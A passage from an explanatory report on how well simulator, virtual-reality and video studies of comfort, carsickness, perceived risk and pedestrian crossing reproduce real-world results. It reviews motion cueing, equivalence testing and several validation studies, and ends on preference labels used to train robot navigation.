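The gallery result belongs in the last row. Lakens's example of a result that passed is an experiment on whether seeing organic food makes people's moral judgments harsher. With about 90 people per group, the averages differed by 0.03 on a seven-point scale. The margin was 0.384, and both tests were significant (p = 0.001 and p = 0.004).

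### How many people equivalence takes

Researchers can estimate the number of people they need in each group from a formula that Lakens gives:

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)²/Δ²

Δ is the margin in standard deviations. For a 5% error rate in each test, z₁ is 1.645. For 80% power, z₂ is 1.282, which splits the 20% risk of failure evenly between the two ends of the margin. For a margin of half a standard deviation, the formula gives 2 × 2.927²/0.25, or about 69 people per group. Halving the margin to a quarter of a standard deviation quadruples the number to about 275.

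The next table applies the same reasoning to simple comparisons between two groups. All differences are in standard deviations, with 80% power.

| People per group | Smallest true difference that a significance test can detect | Smallest margin for an equivalence test |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (gallery tour) | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 14 (security task) | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 30 (conversation with Roboy) | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 40 (following and picture tasks) | 0.6 | 0.7 |
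| 69 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The margins in the last column are based on a true difference of exactly zero, which is unlikely when one group wears a headset and the other stands beside a robot. If the true difference is 0.2 standard deviations, showing that it is below 0.5 takes about 138 people per group, twice as many as if it were zero.

Testing the same people in both settings requires far fewer participants. If their scores in the two settings have a correlation of 0.5, about 35 people can replace two groups of 69, and a higher correlation reduces the number further. The drawback is that the first encounter can affect how people judge the second.

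The margin should depend on what the researchers will do with the result. If a robot may be used only when average discomfort stays below 3, and the average in simulation is 2.6, an error of 0.4 points could reverse the decision, so the margin has to be smaller than that. When there is no such limit, Lakens suggests using the smallest difference that the researchers have the resources to detect. With 14 people per group, that margin would be more than one standard deviation, and differences within it may still matter.

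Setting the margin in points is also safer than setting it in standard deviations. In the gallery, trust scores varied more in the room than in the headset, so a margin of half a standard deviation would be 6.3 points using the room's standard deviation and 4.2 using the headset's. The same data might pass or fail depending on which one the researchers used.

*Comparing the Consistency of User Studies Conducted in Simulations and Laboratory Settings* (2024) explains that the usual tests cannot show the absence of an effect, and that an equivalence test requires specifying the smallest effect of interest. The researchers did not run an equivalence test. They judged 29 participants to be enough to reveal differences because laboratory studies in the field typically have about that many.

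On average, those participants felt quite safe with the robot in both settings. But one person in the laboratory group felt very uncomfortable with the way it moved, and one person in each group found its size intimidating. The researchers treated these answers as outliers, but they may be the most important ones in the study for an employer whose whole staff will work near the robot.

That employer needs to know what share of people object to the robot. An equivalence test of averages would not show this, because two groups can have the same average discomfort even if only one includes people who cannot bear the robot. A small sample also leaves the share very uncertain. If none of 14 people in a simulation objects, the true share of objectors could still be as high as 19% (at 95% confidence). With 69 people and no objectors, that upper limit falls to about 4%.

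## Comfort in a self-driving car on a test track and in simulators

A factory worker judges a passing vehicle mostly by sight and sound, but a passenger in a self-driving car also feels each turn and stop. Researchers who study ride comfort therefore often put people on a moving platform. No platform can travel as far as a car, so engineers have to choose which parts of the ride to leave out.

### Six lane changes and six ways to brake

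In a 2017 study, researchers at the carmaker Daimler and two German universities tested whether people rate comfort the same way on such a platform as in a car. Of their 72 participants, 28 rode in a Mercedes that drove itself on a closed track. The other 44 experienced the same manoeuvres in Daimler's simulator, 22 in each of two configurations.

In the lane changes, the car accelerated to 50 km/h and moved left to avoid a stationary vehicle. The six versions differed mainly in peak sideways acceleration, which ranged from 0.43 to 2.68 m/s², and in how early the peak came. In the braking manoeuvres, the car came up behind a vehicle moving at 10 km/h and slowed down. These versions differed in how early and how abruptly the car started to brake, and in how quickly it adapted to the slower vehicle. The researchers based these values on driving that people had called comfortable on real roads,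 so they expected every version to be comfortable, but not equally so. They also kept the start of the lane change constant so that people would rate the movement and not the risk of a collision.

After each manoeuvre, participants rated how well it matched the comfortable automated driving they would want, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("exactly this way").

The simulator was a dome with a full-size car inside, mounted on a six-legged platform that slid along a 12.5-metre rail. The researchers could use the rail's length to simulate braking when the car faced along it, or lane changes when the car faced across it. In the crosswise configuration, they reproduced the full sideways acceleration they had measured on the track. The table compares each configuration with the track.

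| | Car facing along the rail | Car facing across the rail |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways acceleration reproduced | 50% | 100% |
| Braking and forward acceleration reproduced | 60% | 17% |
| Lane changes, overall comfort | No significant difference (p = 0.17) | Lower than on the track (p = 0.005) |
| Lane changes, differences between versions | No significant mismatch (p = 0.16) | Clear mismatch (p < 0.0001) |
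| Braking, overall comfort | No significant difference (p = 0.42) | Borderline (p = 0.05) |
| Braking, differences between versions | No significant mismatch (p = 0.24) | Borderline (p = 0.05) |

The researchers concluded that the first configuration had both relative and absolute validity. The second had only weak relative validity for braking and none for lane changes, the manoeuvre it should have reproduced best. With the full sideways motion, even a small increase in peak acceleration made people much less comfortable, while the same increase on the track made them only slightly less comfortable. A designer who relied on that configuration would make the car change lanes more gently than passengers need.

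The evidence against the second configuration is stronger than the evidence for the first. The researchers ran no equivalence test, and with groups of 28 and 22, they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in overall comfort only if it was about 0.8 standard deviations or more. Still, in the first configuration, the mismatch in how people rated the six lane changes accounted for only 3% of the variation that other effects left unexplained, compared with 17% in the second.

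### How a platform imitates a moving car

Engineers call the conversion of a car's movements into a platform's movements *motion cueing*. The basic difficulty is distance. Suppose a car starts from rest, speeds up smoothly and brakes to a halt again, with its acceleration following a sine wave. The distance it covers is

d = aT²/(2π)

where a is the peak acceleration and T is the duration of the whole movement. With a peak of 2 m/s², which is ordinary in traffic, a movement of 5 seconds takes 8 metres and one of 10 seconds takes 32 metres. Bos, Nooij and Souman (2021), in *(Im)possibilities of studying carsickness in a driving simulator*, calculate such distances for a range of everyday accelerations and note that the usual six-legged platform can move less than 1 to 2 metres.

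The simplest remedy is *motion scaling*, which multiplies every acceleration by a fixed factor. At 50%, the 5-second movement needs 4 metres instead of 8. That is still too far for most platforms, so engineers add a filter called a *washout*. The platform reproduces the start of an acceleration, when the push changes quickly, then slides gently back towards the centre while the simulated car is still accelerating. Passengers feel the onset but not the long, steady part that follows. If the platform returns too fast, they also feel a push in the wrong direction.

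Tilting a simulator's cabin can imitate some of the steady part of a car's acceleration. If the cabin leans back and the picture tilts with it, gravity presses the passenger into the seat, much as acceleration does. A tilt of angle θ imitates an acceleration of 9.81 × sin θ m/s², so 2 m/s² takes a tilt of about 12 degrees. The platform has to turn slowly enough that people don't notice the rotation, and Bos and colleagues give a usual limit of 2 to 3 degrees per second. At 3 degrees per second, the 12-degree tilt takes about 4 seconds, and a quick lane change would be nearly over by then. The tilt for 1 m/s² takes about 2 seconds.

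The limit also affects the end of a manoeuvre. Kolff, Jacumet and colleagues (2024), in *Motion Cueing in BMW's Driving Simulation Center*, point out that a cabin that tilts slowly cannot return to level at once, so passengers still feel an acceleration after it has stopped. In BMW's experience, ordinary drivers like tilt despite this, but expert drivers don't.

### Why half the motion may feel right

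The Daimler researchers recommend reproducing about 50% to 60% of the real acceleration. They tested only two settings, but their recommendation agrees with earlier slalom and lane-change studies, which favoured roughly 40% to 75%. Similarly, when BMW reproduced a slalom at full strength on one of its largest simulators, participants found the motion too strong.

The most likely explanation is that people underestimate speed in a simulated scene. If the car seems to be doing 35 km/h, the sideways push of a lane change at 50 km/h feels too strong for what the passenger sees. Bos and colleagues describe a supporting experiment in which people sat on a moving platform and adjusted the motion in the picture until it seemed to match the platform's. The participants set the visual motion considerably larger than the physical motion, though the gap narrowed when the picture was wider or contained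 more objects. So the best scaling factor probably depends on the screen as well as the platform, and 50% to 60% is a starting point that each laboratory would have to check.

Other explanations remain possible, because the two Daimler configurations differed in more than sideways motion. The one that failed reproduced 100% of the sideways acceleration but only 17% of the braking. Kolff and colleagues report that people at BMW often preferred motion that was equally reduced in all directions, even when unequal scaling came closer to the real car, but they had not yet tested this in an experiment. *Effect of motion mismatches on ratings of motion incongruence and simulator sickness* (Kolff, Himmels and colleagues, 2025) later tested 52 BMW employees on the same recorded city drive twelve times with different motion settings. Unequal scaling had no significant effect of its own, which makes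 it a less likely explanation. But participants rated how well the motion fitted the drive, and comfort ratings could respond differently. The BMW engineers also found that large movements magnify any flaw in the motion, which could have spoiled the full-strength lane changes too.

Asking people which setting feels most realistic may not be a good way to choose the scaling factor. In the BMW experiment, Kolff and colleagues found no significant difference in realism between 40% and 80% of the real motion. In *Reducing Discomfort in Driving Simulators* (Kotian, Jain and colleagues, 2025), people noticed when the platform stood still, but gave similar realism scores to three kinds of motion that differed considerably in strength. Yet in the Daimler simulator, the motion setting appears to have determined whether comfort ratings matched those from the track. Only a comparison with a real car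 can show which setting gives the right ratings.

Some newer software makes this harder because it plans ahead and varies the scaling factor to use whatever travel the platform has free at each moment. Kolff and colleagues give the example of two similar corners, one taken at 40 km/h and the other at 80. In a car, doubling the speed quadruples the sideways acceleration. The software might reproduce the slow corner at full strength and the fast one at a quarter, so that both feel the same. A passenger who then rated them as equally comfortable would be right about the platform, but the rating wouldn't hold for the car. Anyone comparing driving styles in a simulator should therefore check that the platform preserves the differences between them, at least in proportion.

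### Professional drivers judge two steering aids

Wei, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of a Dynamic Driving Simulator for ADAS Development*, compared more detailed judgments. Twenty-two professional drivers tested two systems in a real car and then in a moving-platform simulator that ran the same control software. One system steers only when the car is about to leave its lane, and the other steers continuously to keep the car in the middle. Drivers rated each quality from 1 to 10 and could note whether something was too strong or too weak, such as the steering.

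The overall ratings of safety, performance and interaction with the driver did not differ significantly between car and simulator for either system. Three of the more specific qualities did:

- The lane-departure system seemed to intervene more weakly in the simulator.
- Drivers also found that system easier to override there.
- The lane-centring system seemed more consistent in the simulator. Several drivers said that in the car it behaved differently on the left and right sides of the lane. Wei and colleagues suspect the slope of the real road surface, which their virtual road lacked.

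The third difference matters because, in both settings, drivers who felt that a system was consistent also tended to feel safe with it. A test on a perfectly flat virtual road could therefore make a system seem safer than it would on a real one.

Sideways jolts also seemed milder in the simulator, but the difference was not significant. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the motion settings, which reproduced 75% of the sideways acceleration and filtered out its slowest parts. This fits poorly with the Daimler recommendation of 50% to 60%, which implies that 75% should have felt slightly too strong. The best factor may depend on who is judging and what they are asked to judge. Professional drivers may know better what a real jolt feels like, or people may judge a steering intervention differently from a lane change they sit through as passengers.

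Wei and colleagues claim absolute validity for the overall ratings, but their evidence is again only that the differences were not statistically significant, in a sample of 22 drivers. The differences for overall performance were large enough that the researchers recommend examining them again. Every driver also tested the real car first and may have remembered it when rating the simulator.

For the three mismatched qualities, they claim relative validity because drivers who gave high ratings in the car also tended to do so in the simulator. This shows that the same drivers tended to be generous in both settings, but not that the simulator would rank two versions of a system correctly, because the drivers tested only one version of each.

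Drivers can also give similar average ratings for different reasons. In the simulator, drivers felt less safe with the lane-departure system if they thought it let the car drift far over the line. This perceived drift explained 42% of the variation in safety ratings in the simulator but none in the real car. Wei and colleagues ran many such analyses on few drivers, so this result may be due to chance. If it is real, reducing the drift would improve safety ratings in the simulator but not in the real car.

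### Carsickness

Carsickness builds up over many minutes and can make a ride unbearable even if each manoeuvre is comfortable. In *Validation of a moving base driving simulator for motion sickness research*, Talsma, Hassanain and colleagues (2023) drove 25 people around a closed airfield track and recreated the ride for them in a simulator. Each person took the two rides on different days, in random order, and solved Sudoku puzzles to keep their eyes off the road. Calm driving alternated with slaloms and stop-and-go driving. The driver used a metronome to repeat these manoeuvres every 5 seconds, which is about the most sickening rhythm known. Every 30 seconds, passengers rated their sickness from 0 (no problems) to 10 (vomiting), and the ride ended if they reached 7.

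The average sickness score was 3.43 in the car and 1.33 in the simulator. Of the 24 people with complete records, 14 stopped the car ride early and none stopped the simulator ride.

The motion settings can explain most of this. Talsma and colleagues reproduced 70% of the forward acceleration and 50% of the sideways acceleration, close to what the Daimler researchers recommend. But their washout filter was designed to remove slow movements, and a push that repeats every 5 seconds counts as slow. By a rough calculation from their settings, the filter and the scaling together would let through only about 7% of the slalom's sideways motion. They distort a brief lane change less, because much of what passengers notice is the onset. This is probably why ratings of single manoeuvres can transfer from a simulator that makes hardly anyone sick.

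Sickness rose faster during the slaloms and stop-and-go driving than during calm driving in both the car and the simulator, but the difference was smaller in the simulator. If a company asked simulator passengers to choose between a brisk driving style and a gentle one, many might choose the brisk style because they would hardly feel its main drawback, sickness. The same passengers could prefer the gentle style after 20 minutes in the car.

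*Does the testing environment matter?* (Papaioannou and Shyrokau, 2026) found a similar gap with a different simulator. In the simulator, 28 people watched sports videos on a tablet during a replay of a recorded road drive. Another 47 people had experienced the drive on the road and a recreation of it on a compact test track. After 25 minutes, sickness averaged 2.74 on the road, 2.34 on the test track and 1.07 in the simulator. The two groups had reported similar susceptibility to motion sickness beforehand, so differences between the participants are unlikely to explain the gap.

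For the first 12 minutes, sickness in the simulator did not differ significantly from sickness on the road or the track. Papaioannou and Shyrokau suggest that simulator results might be valid up to a certain level of sickness. A simpler explanation is that hardly anyone was sick yet, in which case the early agreement is only weak evidence that the simulator is valid.

### Can a conversion factor rescue the simulator?

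Talsma and colleagues propose converting simulator sickness into car sickness with a factor that depends on the simulator. In their experiment the factor would be 3.43/1.33, or 2.6. The final road and simulator scores in the 2026 experiment also give 2.6. The agreement is probably a coincidence, since one ratio uses averages over a whole ride and the other uses scores from the end of a different ride.

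A single factor would also fail within each experiment. It should be about 1 in the first minutes, when results in the car and simulator hardly differed, and it would have to vary between symptoms. On a questionnaire that Talsma and colleagues gave after each ride, stomach symptoms scored 53.5 in the car and 22.8 in the simulator, while dizziness and related symptoms scored 51.6 and 35.5. Some passengers felt sick only in the car, and multiplying their simulator score of zero by 2.6 would still predict no sickness.

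Researchers also can't calculate the factor from the motion alone. By a standard formula for how sickening a movement is, the simulator in the 2026 experiment delivered a dose 9 to 10 times smaller than the road did, but reported sickness was only 61% lower. Sickness may not rise in proportion to the dose, or the simulator may have caused additional sickness.

The objections by Bos and colleagues center on the second possibility. They argue that a simulator takes away some causes of carsickness and adds others that no car has, such as a tilting cabin, a picture at a fixed distance and visible motion that doesn't match what the body feels. They say nobody can study carsickness in a simulator that doesn't move. A blindfolded passenger who gets sick in a car would most likely feel fine there, so any sickness must come from the picture. They accept a simulator only if it reproduces the car's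 real motion and shows no artificial view through the windows.

Bos and colleagues direct this argument at the Daimler conclusion that simulators are useful for studying comfort. The argument has limited force against the Daimler experiment, because participants rated short manoeuvres and reported little or no sickness, and their ratings in one configuration resembled those from the track. It is much stronger when researchers want to know whether a ride will make people sick or whether a remedy will help.

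An experiment by Kotian and colleagues shows how reducing sickness in a simulator could mislead researchers about comfort on the road. Twenty people sat through the same simulated city drive on four days, each time with different motion software. Software designed to reduce the conflict between what people saw and felt lowered average sickness from about 3 to 2 or less. One person dropped out with that software, compared with four and six with the two other kinds of motion. The simulated car drove identically each time, so the improvement does not correspond to a more comfortable ride on the road.

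Kotian and colleagues also calculate that the more sickening settings would make people nearly as sick as the real drive. Such a match would not by itself prove absolute validity, because part of the sickness may come from the picture on the screen. In that case, relying on the match could lead researchers to the wrong remedy. For example, a smoother driving style might cure carsickness but do little for people made sick by the screen.

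Simulators may be more useful for finding out *who* gets sick. In the experiment by Talsma and colleagues, people's average sickness in the simulator correlated with their average sickness in the car at 0.57, so it accounted for about a third of the variation in the car. *Visually induced motion sickness correlates with on-road car sickness* (2025) reports that even sickness from a headset, without a moving platform, was related to how sick 22 people became on the road. A company could use such a test to recruit sensitive passengers for its physical trials, because a few people who never feel ill could make a sickening ride look acceptable.

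## Risk on the road as drivers and pedestrians judge it

A comfortable ride can still seem risky, for instance if the car follows a lorry too closely. People judge this kind of risk largely by sight, so they might judge it the same way in a simulator that cannot move as on a real road. In the 1970s, researchers at a British government laboratory tested whether people who watched a film of a road found the same places dangerous as people who drove along it.

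### Forty-five places on the road and on film

In *Design and validation of a driving simulator for use in perceptual studies*, Watts and Quimby (1979) marked 45 locations on a 16-mile route. Sixty members of the public drove the route in their own cars. At each location they heard a tone and rated their chance of an accident or near miss in the road ahead, from 0 ("no chance") to 10 ("good chance"). Ten non-research staff at the laboratory instead sat in a shortened Mini and rated the same locations on a film shot from a driver's seat. The Mini vibrated and played road noise, but its pedals and steering wheel had no effect on the film.

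Watts and Quimby ranked the locations by perceived risk, once for the drivers and once for the group that watched the film. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.78, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. In the published rankings, the two groups put about 79% of all possible pairs of locations in the same order. An engineer who used the film to decide which of two locations seemed more dangerous would therefore have disagreed with the drivers about one time in five.

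Some of the disagreement came from the traffic. One crossing ranked as the second most dangerous place on film, where a pedestrian was about to step onto it, but only 25th on the road, where drivers seldom met anyone using it. Another location ranked 9th on the road and 31st on film, for no obvious reason.

A rank correlation doesn't depend on how high the ratings were, so the result supports relative validity but doesn't test absolute validity. It also compares the pooled rankings of two groups, so it can't show how well an individual's ratings would transfer. Nobody rated the route twice, so we can't tell how close 0.78 is to the best possible result, and two groups of drivers on the same road might not agree much better.

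The 60 drivers also watched a second film with 14 hazardous incidents, such as a cyclist suddenly turning across the car's path. They moved a lever to show how much danger they saw, while electrodes measured their skin conductance. Incidents they rated as more dangerous tended to raise skin conductance more, and the rank correlation was again 0.78. Watts and Quimby describe these reactions as typical of those on the road, but they relied on earlier research and did not measure skin conductance there. The second correlation therefore shows only that two measures agreed inside the simulator.

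### Rating a risk and taking it

The people watching the film could not change the risks they rated. A driver on the road could slow down before a sharp bend and might then rate it as fairly safe. Ratings measure the risk people perceive, while their speed, or the gap they leave, reflects the risk they accept. Someone who is late for work may call a road dangerous and still drive fast on it. A company could therefore learn how much risk passengers accept by letting them set the speed of an automated car, whereas a questionnaire would measure the risk they perceive.

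Bella (2008), in *Driving simulator for speed research on two-lane rural roads*, compared drivers' speeds at eleven sites on a road near Rome with the speeds of 40 people who drove a copy of the road in a fixed-base simulator. Speeds did not differ significantly at nine sites. At the other two, which were the least demanding, people drove faster in the simulator, averaging at least 94 km/h there. Bella attributes this to a difference in how risky the two roads seemed.

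If that is right, the agreement at the other nine sites may be only weak evidence about perceived risk. Drivers slow down for a tight bend in a simulator too, because they will leave the lane if they take it too fast. On an easy stretch, little besides caution limits their speed, so a loss of caution should be most visible there.

A weakened sense of speed could produce the same result. Drivers judge their speed partly from the scenery moving past and from the movement of the car. If a simulator leaves some of this out, 94 km/h may feel like 80, and a driver who accepts the same risk as on the road will go faster without realising it. A wider screen might restore the sense of speed, but it would not help if Bella's explanation is right, because a simulated crash would still pose no danger.

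In *Speed perception and actual speed in a driving simulator and real-world*, Hussain, Alhajyaseen and colleagues (2019) covered the speedometer and asked people to drive at 50, 70, 80 and 100 km/h and say when they had reached each speed. People did this on roads in Doha and in a simulated copy of those roads. Among the 35 people analysed, the actual speed when they said they had reached the target did not differ significantly between road and simulator for any of the four targets. This is evidence that simulators do not weaken people's sense of speed, at least when the screens cover 135 degrees, although a test with 35 people could miss a modest error.

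When drivers could see the speedometer, the two settings matched only at 80 km/h. Perhaps drivers who can read their speed all stay so close to the target that even a tiny difference between the settings is statistically significant.

Hussain and colleagues also describe five earlier experiments in which speeds differed between simulator and road. People drove faster in the simulator in four and slower in the fifth. Neither a lack of danger nor a weakened sense of speed would predict the slower driving. Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by fixing the car's speed and asking people to estimate it and rate the risk. If the estimates match those on the road but the risk ratings are lower, the missing danger is the more likely cause of the faster driving.

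### The gap to the car in front

People tend to be more cautious in a simulator when they judge the distance to another car, although drivers who go faster there seem less cautious. In *Comparing the Perception of Critical Longitudinal Distances*, Purucker, Rüger and colleagues had 90 people follow a car at 50 km/h. Thirty used a simulator with a moving platform, 30 drove a real car on a test track, and 30 drove a real car on a track while wearing an opaque headset that showed a virtual road.

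Each person followed a car at three *time headways*, meaning the time it takes to cover the distance to the car in front. The headways were 0.75, 1.5 and 2.25 seconds, or about 10, 21 and 31 metres at that speed. People then rated how critical the situation was, from 0 (imperceptible) to 10 (uncontrollable). A rating of 7 or more meant that drivers would not accept the situation in real traffic.

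Shorter headways seemed more critical to participants on the track, in the simulator and in the hybrid setting, which supports relative validity. Criticality ratings tended to be higher in the simulator than on the track, but not significantly so (p = 0.15). Ratings were highest in the hybrid setting, where they were significantly higher than in the simulator (p < 0.01).

Purucker and colleagues fitted a statistical model that can convert this difference into seconds of headway. In the model, one more second of headway lowers the criticality score by 2.70, and being in the hybrid instead of the simulator raises it by 0.94. Drivers in the hybrid therefore needed about 0.35 seconds more headway (0.94 / 2.70), or almost 5 metres, to judge the situation as equally critical. An automated car that kept this extra distance in city traffic would encourage other drivers to cut in.

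Purucker and colleagues suggest that missing visual and bodily sensations could make following another car seem more critical. Missing motion can't be the main cause in the hybrid, because its drivers felt all the movements of a real car and still gave the highest ratings. The headset is a likelier cause. If it made the car in front look closer than it was, the gap would seem more critical, much as the factory vehicle seemed more threatening. But driving a real car without seeing the real track may also be unnerving.

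What people did with the gap didn't always match how they rated it. Once they had reached the target headway, the guidance stopped and they had to hold the distance themselves. In the simulator, the headways they kept were mostly shorter than the target, while in the hybrid they tended to be longer. A researcher who recorded only the headways might conclude that the simulator makes drivers bolder, although its drivers, if anything, rated the gaps as more critical than drivers on the track did. (The short headways could also reflect poor control of the simulated car, since people had instructions to keep the distance constant.)

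### How often a simulator matches the road

Wynne, Beanland and Salmon (2019), in *Systematic review of driving simulator validation studies*, examined 44 studies that compared simulated driving with driving on a road. The simulators achieved absolute or relative validity in about half of the studies, and the results were not valid in a third. More realistic simulators were not reliably more valid.

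Absolute validity on its own is rarer. Groeger and Murphy's *Driver performance under simulated and actual driving conditions* cites a 2011 review in which only six of 33 studies demonstrated it. Three of the six concerned speed, and the others bodily responses, hazard ratings and braking reaction time. Even six may be an overcount, because a study had only to find no significant difference between simulated and real driving.

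Simulators reproduce the direction of a change in speed more easily than the speed itself. Knapper, Christoph and colleagues (2015), in *Comparing a driving simulator to the real road regarding distracted driving speed*, had the same 16 people drive a route twice on the road and twice in a simulator. Average speeds were not equivalent, but tasks such as talking on the phone changed them in the same direction in both settings.

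Two simulators can also agree with each other without matching the road. Groeger and Murphy had 30 drivers use a full-sized simulator, use a desktop version with the same software, and take a road test with a professional assessor, in an order that varied from person to person. The two simulators gave largely the same results, but these had little relation to the faults the assessor recorded. Part of the reason may be that the simulators measured things like speed and reaction time, while the assessor noted errors in signalling or observation. Still, agreement between two displays, such as a headset and a screen, is poor evidence that either one matches reality.

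### Stepping in front of a car

A pedestrian facing an automated car has to judge a machine from outside, as the factory workers did. Schneider and Bengler (2020), in *Virtually the same?*, reviewed virtual reality experiments with pedestrians and found few thorough validation studies. About two thirds of the tasks in the experiments involved crossing a street.

*The Reality of Virtual Reality* (Bhagavathula, Williams and colleagues, 2018) is one of the few direct comparisons. On a real road and in a virtual copy, people said whether they would cross in front of an approaching vehicle, estimated its speed and distance, and rated the safety and risk of crossing. Most of these judgments did not differ significantly, but the speed estimates did. *Pedestrian Crossing Decisions in Virtual Environments* (Schneider, Maruhn and colleagues, 2021) reports that the vehicle seemed faster in virtual reality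 and that the intention to cross was lower there than on the real road, where it was 26.5%.

The same team's longer report, *Virtual Reality as a Tool to Evaluate Pedestrian Safety* (Bhagavathula, Williams and colleagues, 2020), appears to describe the same experiment and reports no significant difference in crossing intention. It recommends virtual reality for studies with vehicle speeds of up to 25 miles per hour (40 km/h). This limit makes sense if misjudging speed matters more when vehicles are fast, but the claim that risk ratings match again rests on non-significant differences.

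Schneider and colleagues ran a larger comparison with three separate groups of 30. One group stood beside a test track near Munich. The other two saw a virtual copy of it, one in a headset and the other in a *CAVE*, a room whose walls are screens that adjust the picture to the viewer's position. Two cars drove past at 30 or 50 km/h with a gap of 1 to 5 seconds between them. Participants took one step forward if and when they would have crossed. The researchers then used each person's walking speed to calculate whether the second car would have hit them.

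| | Test track | CAVE | Headset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps accepted | 47.5% | 45.0% | 36.0% |
| Accepted crossings that would have ended in a collision | 3.8% | 11.5% | 2.8% |
| Moment of the step, compared with the track | – | 0.3 to 0.6 seconds later | 0.3 to 0.5 seconds later |

People accepted about as many gaps in the CAVE as on the track, but the share of crossings that would have ended in a collision was three times as large. They accepted more of the short gaps and started later. People in the headset also started late, but they turned down more gaps and so stayed about as safe as on the track.

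People on the test track, who faced physical cars, accepted more gaps than people in either simulator. They also considered their decisions safer and a collision less likely. People in the simulators tended to think, wrongly, that they would be more careful in reality. The factory workers also expected their judgments to transfer better than they did. However, the track group thought they would take more risks on an ordinary street than on the track.

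### Hesitation, distance and speed

*Road crossing decisions in real and virtual environments* (Feldstein and Dyszak, 2020) seems to contradict these results. Thirty people faced an approaching vehicle and stepped back when they felt it was too late to cross. Schneider and colleagues report that people stepped back when the vehicle was on average 2.8 seconds away on the real road, but waited until it was about 2 seconds away in the headset. By that measure, they took more risk in virtual reality.

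Schneider and colleagues suggest that people are slower to make any decision in virtual reality. Hesitating makes them look cautious when the task is to step forward, because they miss a gap, and bold when the task is to step back, because they let the car come closer. The delay of 0.3 to 0.5 seconds that they measured in the headset would account for roughly half of the 0.8-second difference between Feldstein and Dyszak's two settings. The same problem could affect any threshold that people set by reacting to a moving machine. Researchers can check for it by measuring the threshold with the machine both approaching and moving away.

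People may also judge virtual traffic by distance instead of time. A 3-second gap is 25 metres long at 30 km/h and about 42 metres at 50 km/h, but leaves the same time to cross. In both the CAVE and the headset, people accepted gaps of the same duration significantly more often at the higher speed. The effect was not significant on the track, and Schneider and colleagues conclude that simulators make people more sensitive to speed. On the scale of their statistical model, the effect of speed was 2.0 on the track, 3.0 in the CAVE and 3.1 in the headset. The confidence intervals overlap for most of their length, so the evidence for a difference between the settings is weaker than their conclusion suggests.

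If the difference is real, it could reverse a preference. A pedestrian in a headset might prefer an automated car that approaches fast from far away to one that approaches slowly from nearby, even if both would arrive at the same moment. With physical cars, the same person might prefer the slow one.

In simulators, drivers who go too fast and pedestrians who hold back may both be misjudging speed and distance. Drivers press the accelerator harder when they underestimate their own speed, and pedestrians stay on the kerb when they think an oncoming car is closer or faster than it is. If these misjudgments explain the behaviour, a simulator can make people seem reckless in one task and timid in another without changing how much risk they are willing to take.

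### Comparisons with everyday traffic

Pedestrians in an experiment know they are being watched, and they are not in a hurry. Angulo and colleagues (2023), in *Demonstration of virtual reality simulation as a tool*, avoided this in the real-world part of their study by filming 153 people at an ordinary crosswalk in Virginia. They had 49 others cross a virtual copy. *Wait or cross?* (2026), a study of how pedestrians behave in front of automated trucks, reports their results. The critical gap, roughly the gap in traffic that people are as likely to accept as to refuse, was 5.12 seconds on the street and 7 seconds in virtual reality. Walking speed did not differ significantly.

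Comparing only walking speeds would therefore have made the simulation look accurate, even though people in it wanted 37% more time before they would cross. The display may not explain the whole difference, because people on the street had somewhere to go, while volunteers lost nothing by waiting for the next gap.

*Testing the Validity of Multiparticipant Distributed Simulation* reports on a simulation shared by several road users, each using their own simulator. They communicated nonverbally in similar ways to people at comparable places in a real city. This supports relative validity for how road users signal to one another, but it doesn't show whether they felt as much at risk as people in the city.

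*Virtual reality simulations on Pedestrians' perceived risk in interactions with cyclists* (Ayad, Imine and colleagues, 2026) compared how risky encounters with cyclists seemed in virtual reality and on video. Forty-two people wearing headsets walked along a shared path, over a crosswalk and around a blind corner while virtual cyclists rode towards them. They then watched smartphone videos of the same encounters, filmed on the Bologna street that the virtual scenes copied. Perceived risk did not differ significantly between headset and video in any of the three settings, and the shared path seemed the most dangerous.

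Ayad and colleagues treat the videos as the real-world condition, but no cyclist came near the participants in either setting. Everyone also used the headset first, so some may have repeated the ratings they had just given. The experiment is evidence that people give similar ratings with two kinds of display, but both sets of ratings could differ in the same way from ratings made on a street.

Having people walk across a virtual road, instead of taking one step, also distorts how they move. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Differences in street crossing behavior between virtual and real environments*, recorded the movements of 179 people who crossed in a physical setting and in two virtual ones, one with plenty of floor space and one without. Their limb angles hardly changed, but their speed, stride length and path did, and the narrow space distorted their movements badly. Even with plenty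 of space, people walked straight for only about the first 2.8 metres. Zou and colleagues recommend limiting virtual crossings to that distance, which is too short to cross the 4.8-metre lane on the Munich test track.

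## Preference labels given in a headset and on a screen, and the robots trained on them

If a display changes which robot behaviour people prefer, a robot trained on those preferences should also drive differently. De Heuvel and colleagues studied both by having 31 people choose between robot paths in a headset and in two kinds of video, then training a separate simulated robot on the choices from each display. The robot trained on headset choices kept 13 centimetres further from people than the one trained on choices from the overhead video, though it is less certain that the displays caused this difference.

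### Two paths between the same points

A trained navigation policy usually drives the same way whenever it starts from the same place, so it can't supply two paths for people to compare. Researchers can show clips from different scenes instead, but then people may be choosing between the scenes. De Heuvel, Seiler and Bennewitz (2024), in *EnQuery*, trained four policies to drive differently in the same scene. All four begin as copies of one policy that can already reach its goal. Further training then minimises a quantity that includes this term:

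−k × w(d) × Σ(aᵢ − aⱼ)²

Here aᵢ stands for the speed and turning commands of one policy, aⱼ for those of each of the other three, and k sets the strength of the term. The total is lower when the commands differ more, so training makes the policies differ. As the distance d to the goal shrinks from 6 metres to 2 metres, the weight w(d) falls from 1 to 0.5, which lets the paths spread out early and meet again at the end. Some policies came to differ by driving in loops, so the researchers penalised any path that crosses itself.

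For the experiment with human participants, de Heuvel and colleagues placed a standing person and some boxes in a simulated open space. They had two of the four policies steer a robot through it and discarded paths with a collision or a loop. From the resulting 500 pairs, each participant judged 25 in the headset, the same 25 in first-person video and the same 25 in video from above. The 31 participants gave 2,325 labels in total (31 × 25 × 3). They saw the two paths in each pair one after the other, could not replay them and had to pick one.

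Keeping the scene constant should make people's answers more consistent, but *EnQuery* did not test this on people. Its labels came from a program that always chose the path that stayed farther from the person. Policies that give very different commands can also be equally comfortable for the person. For example, one path might go left around a box and the other right, both passing the person at 1.5 metres, and someone forced to choose between them might have no reason to prefer either.

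### Straighter paths on screens

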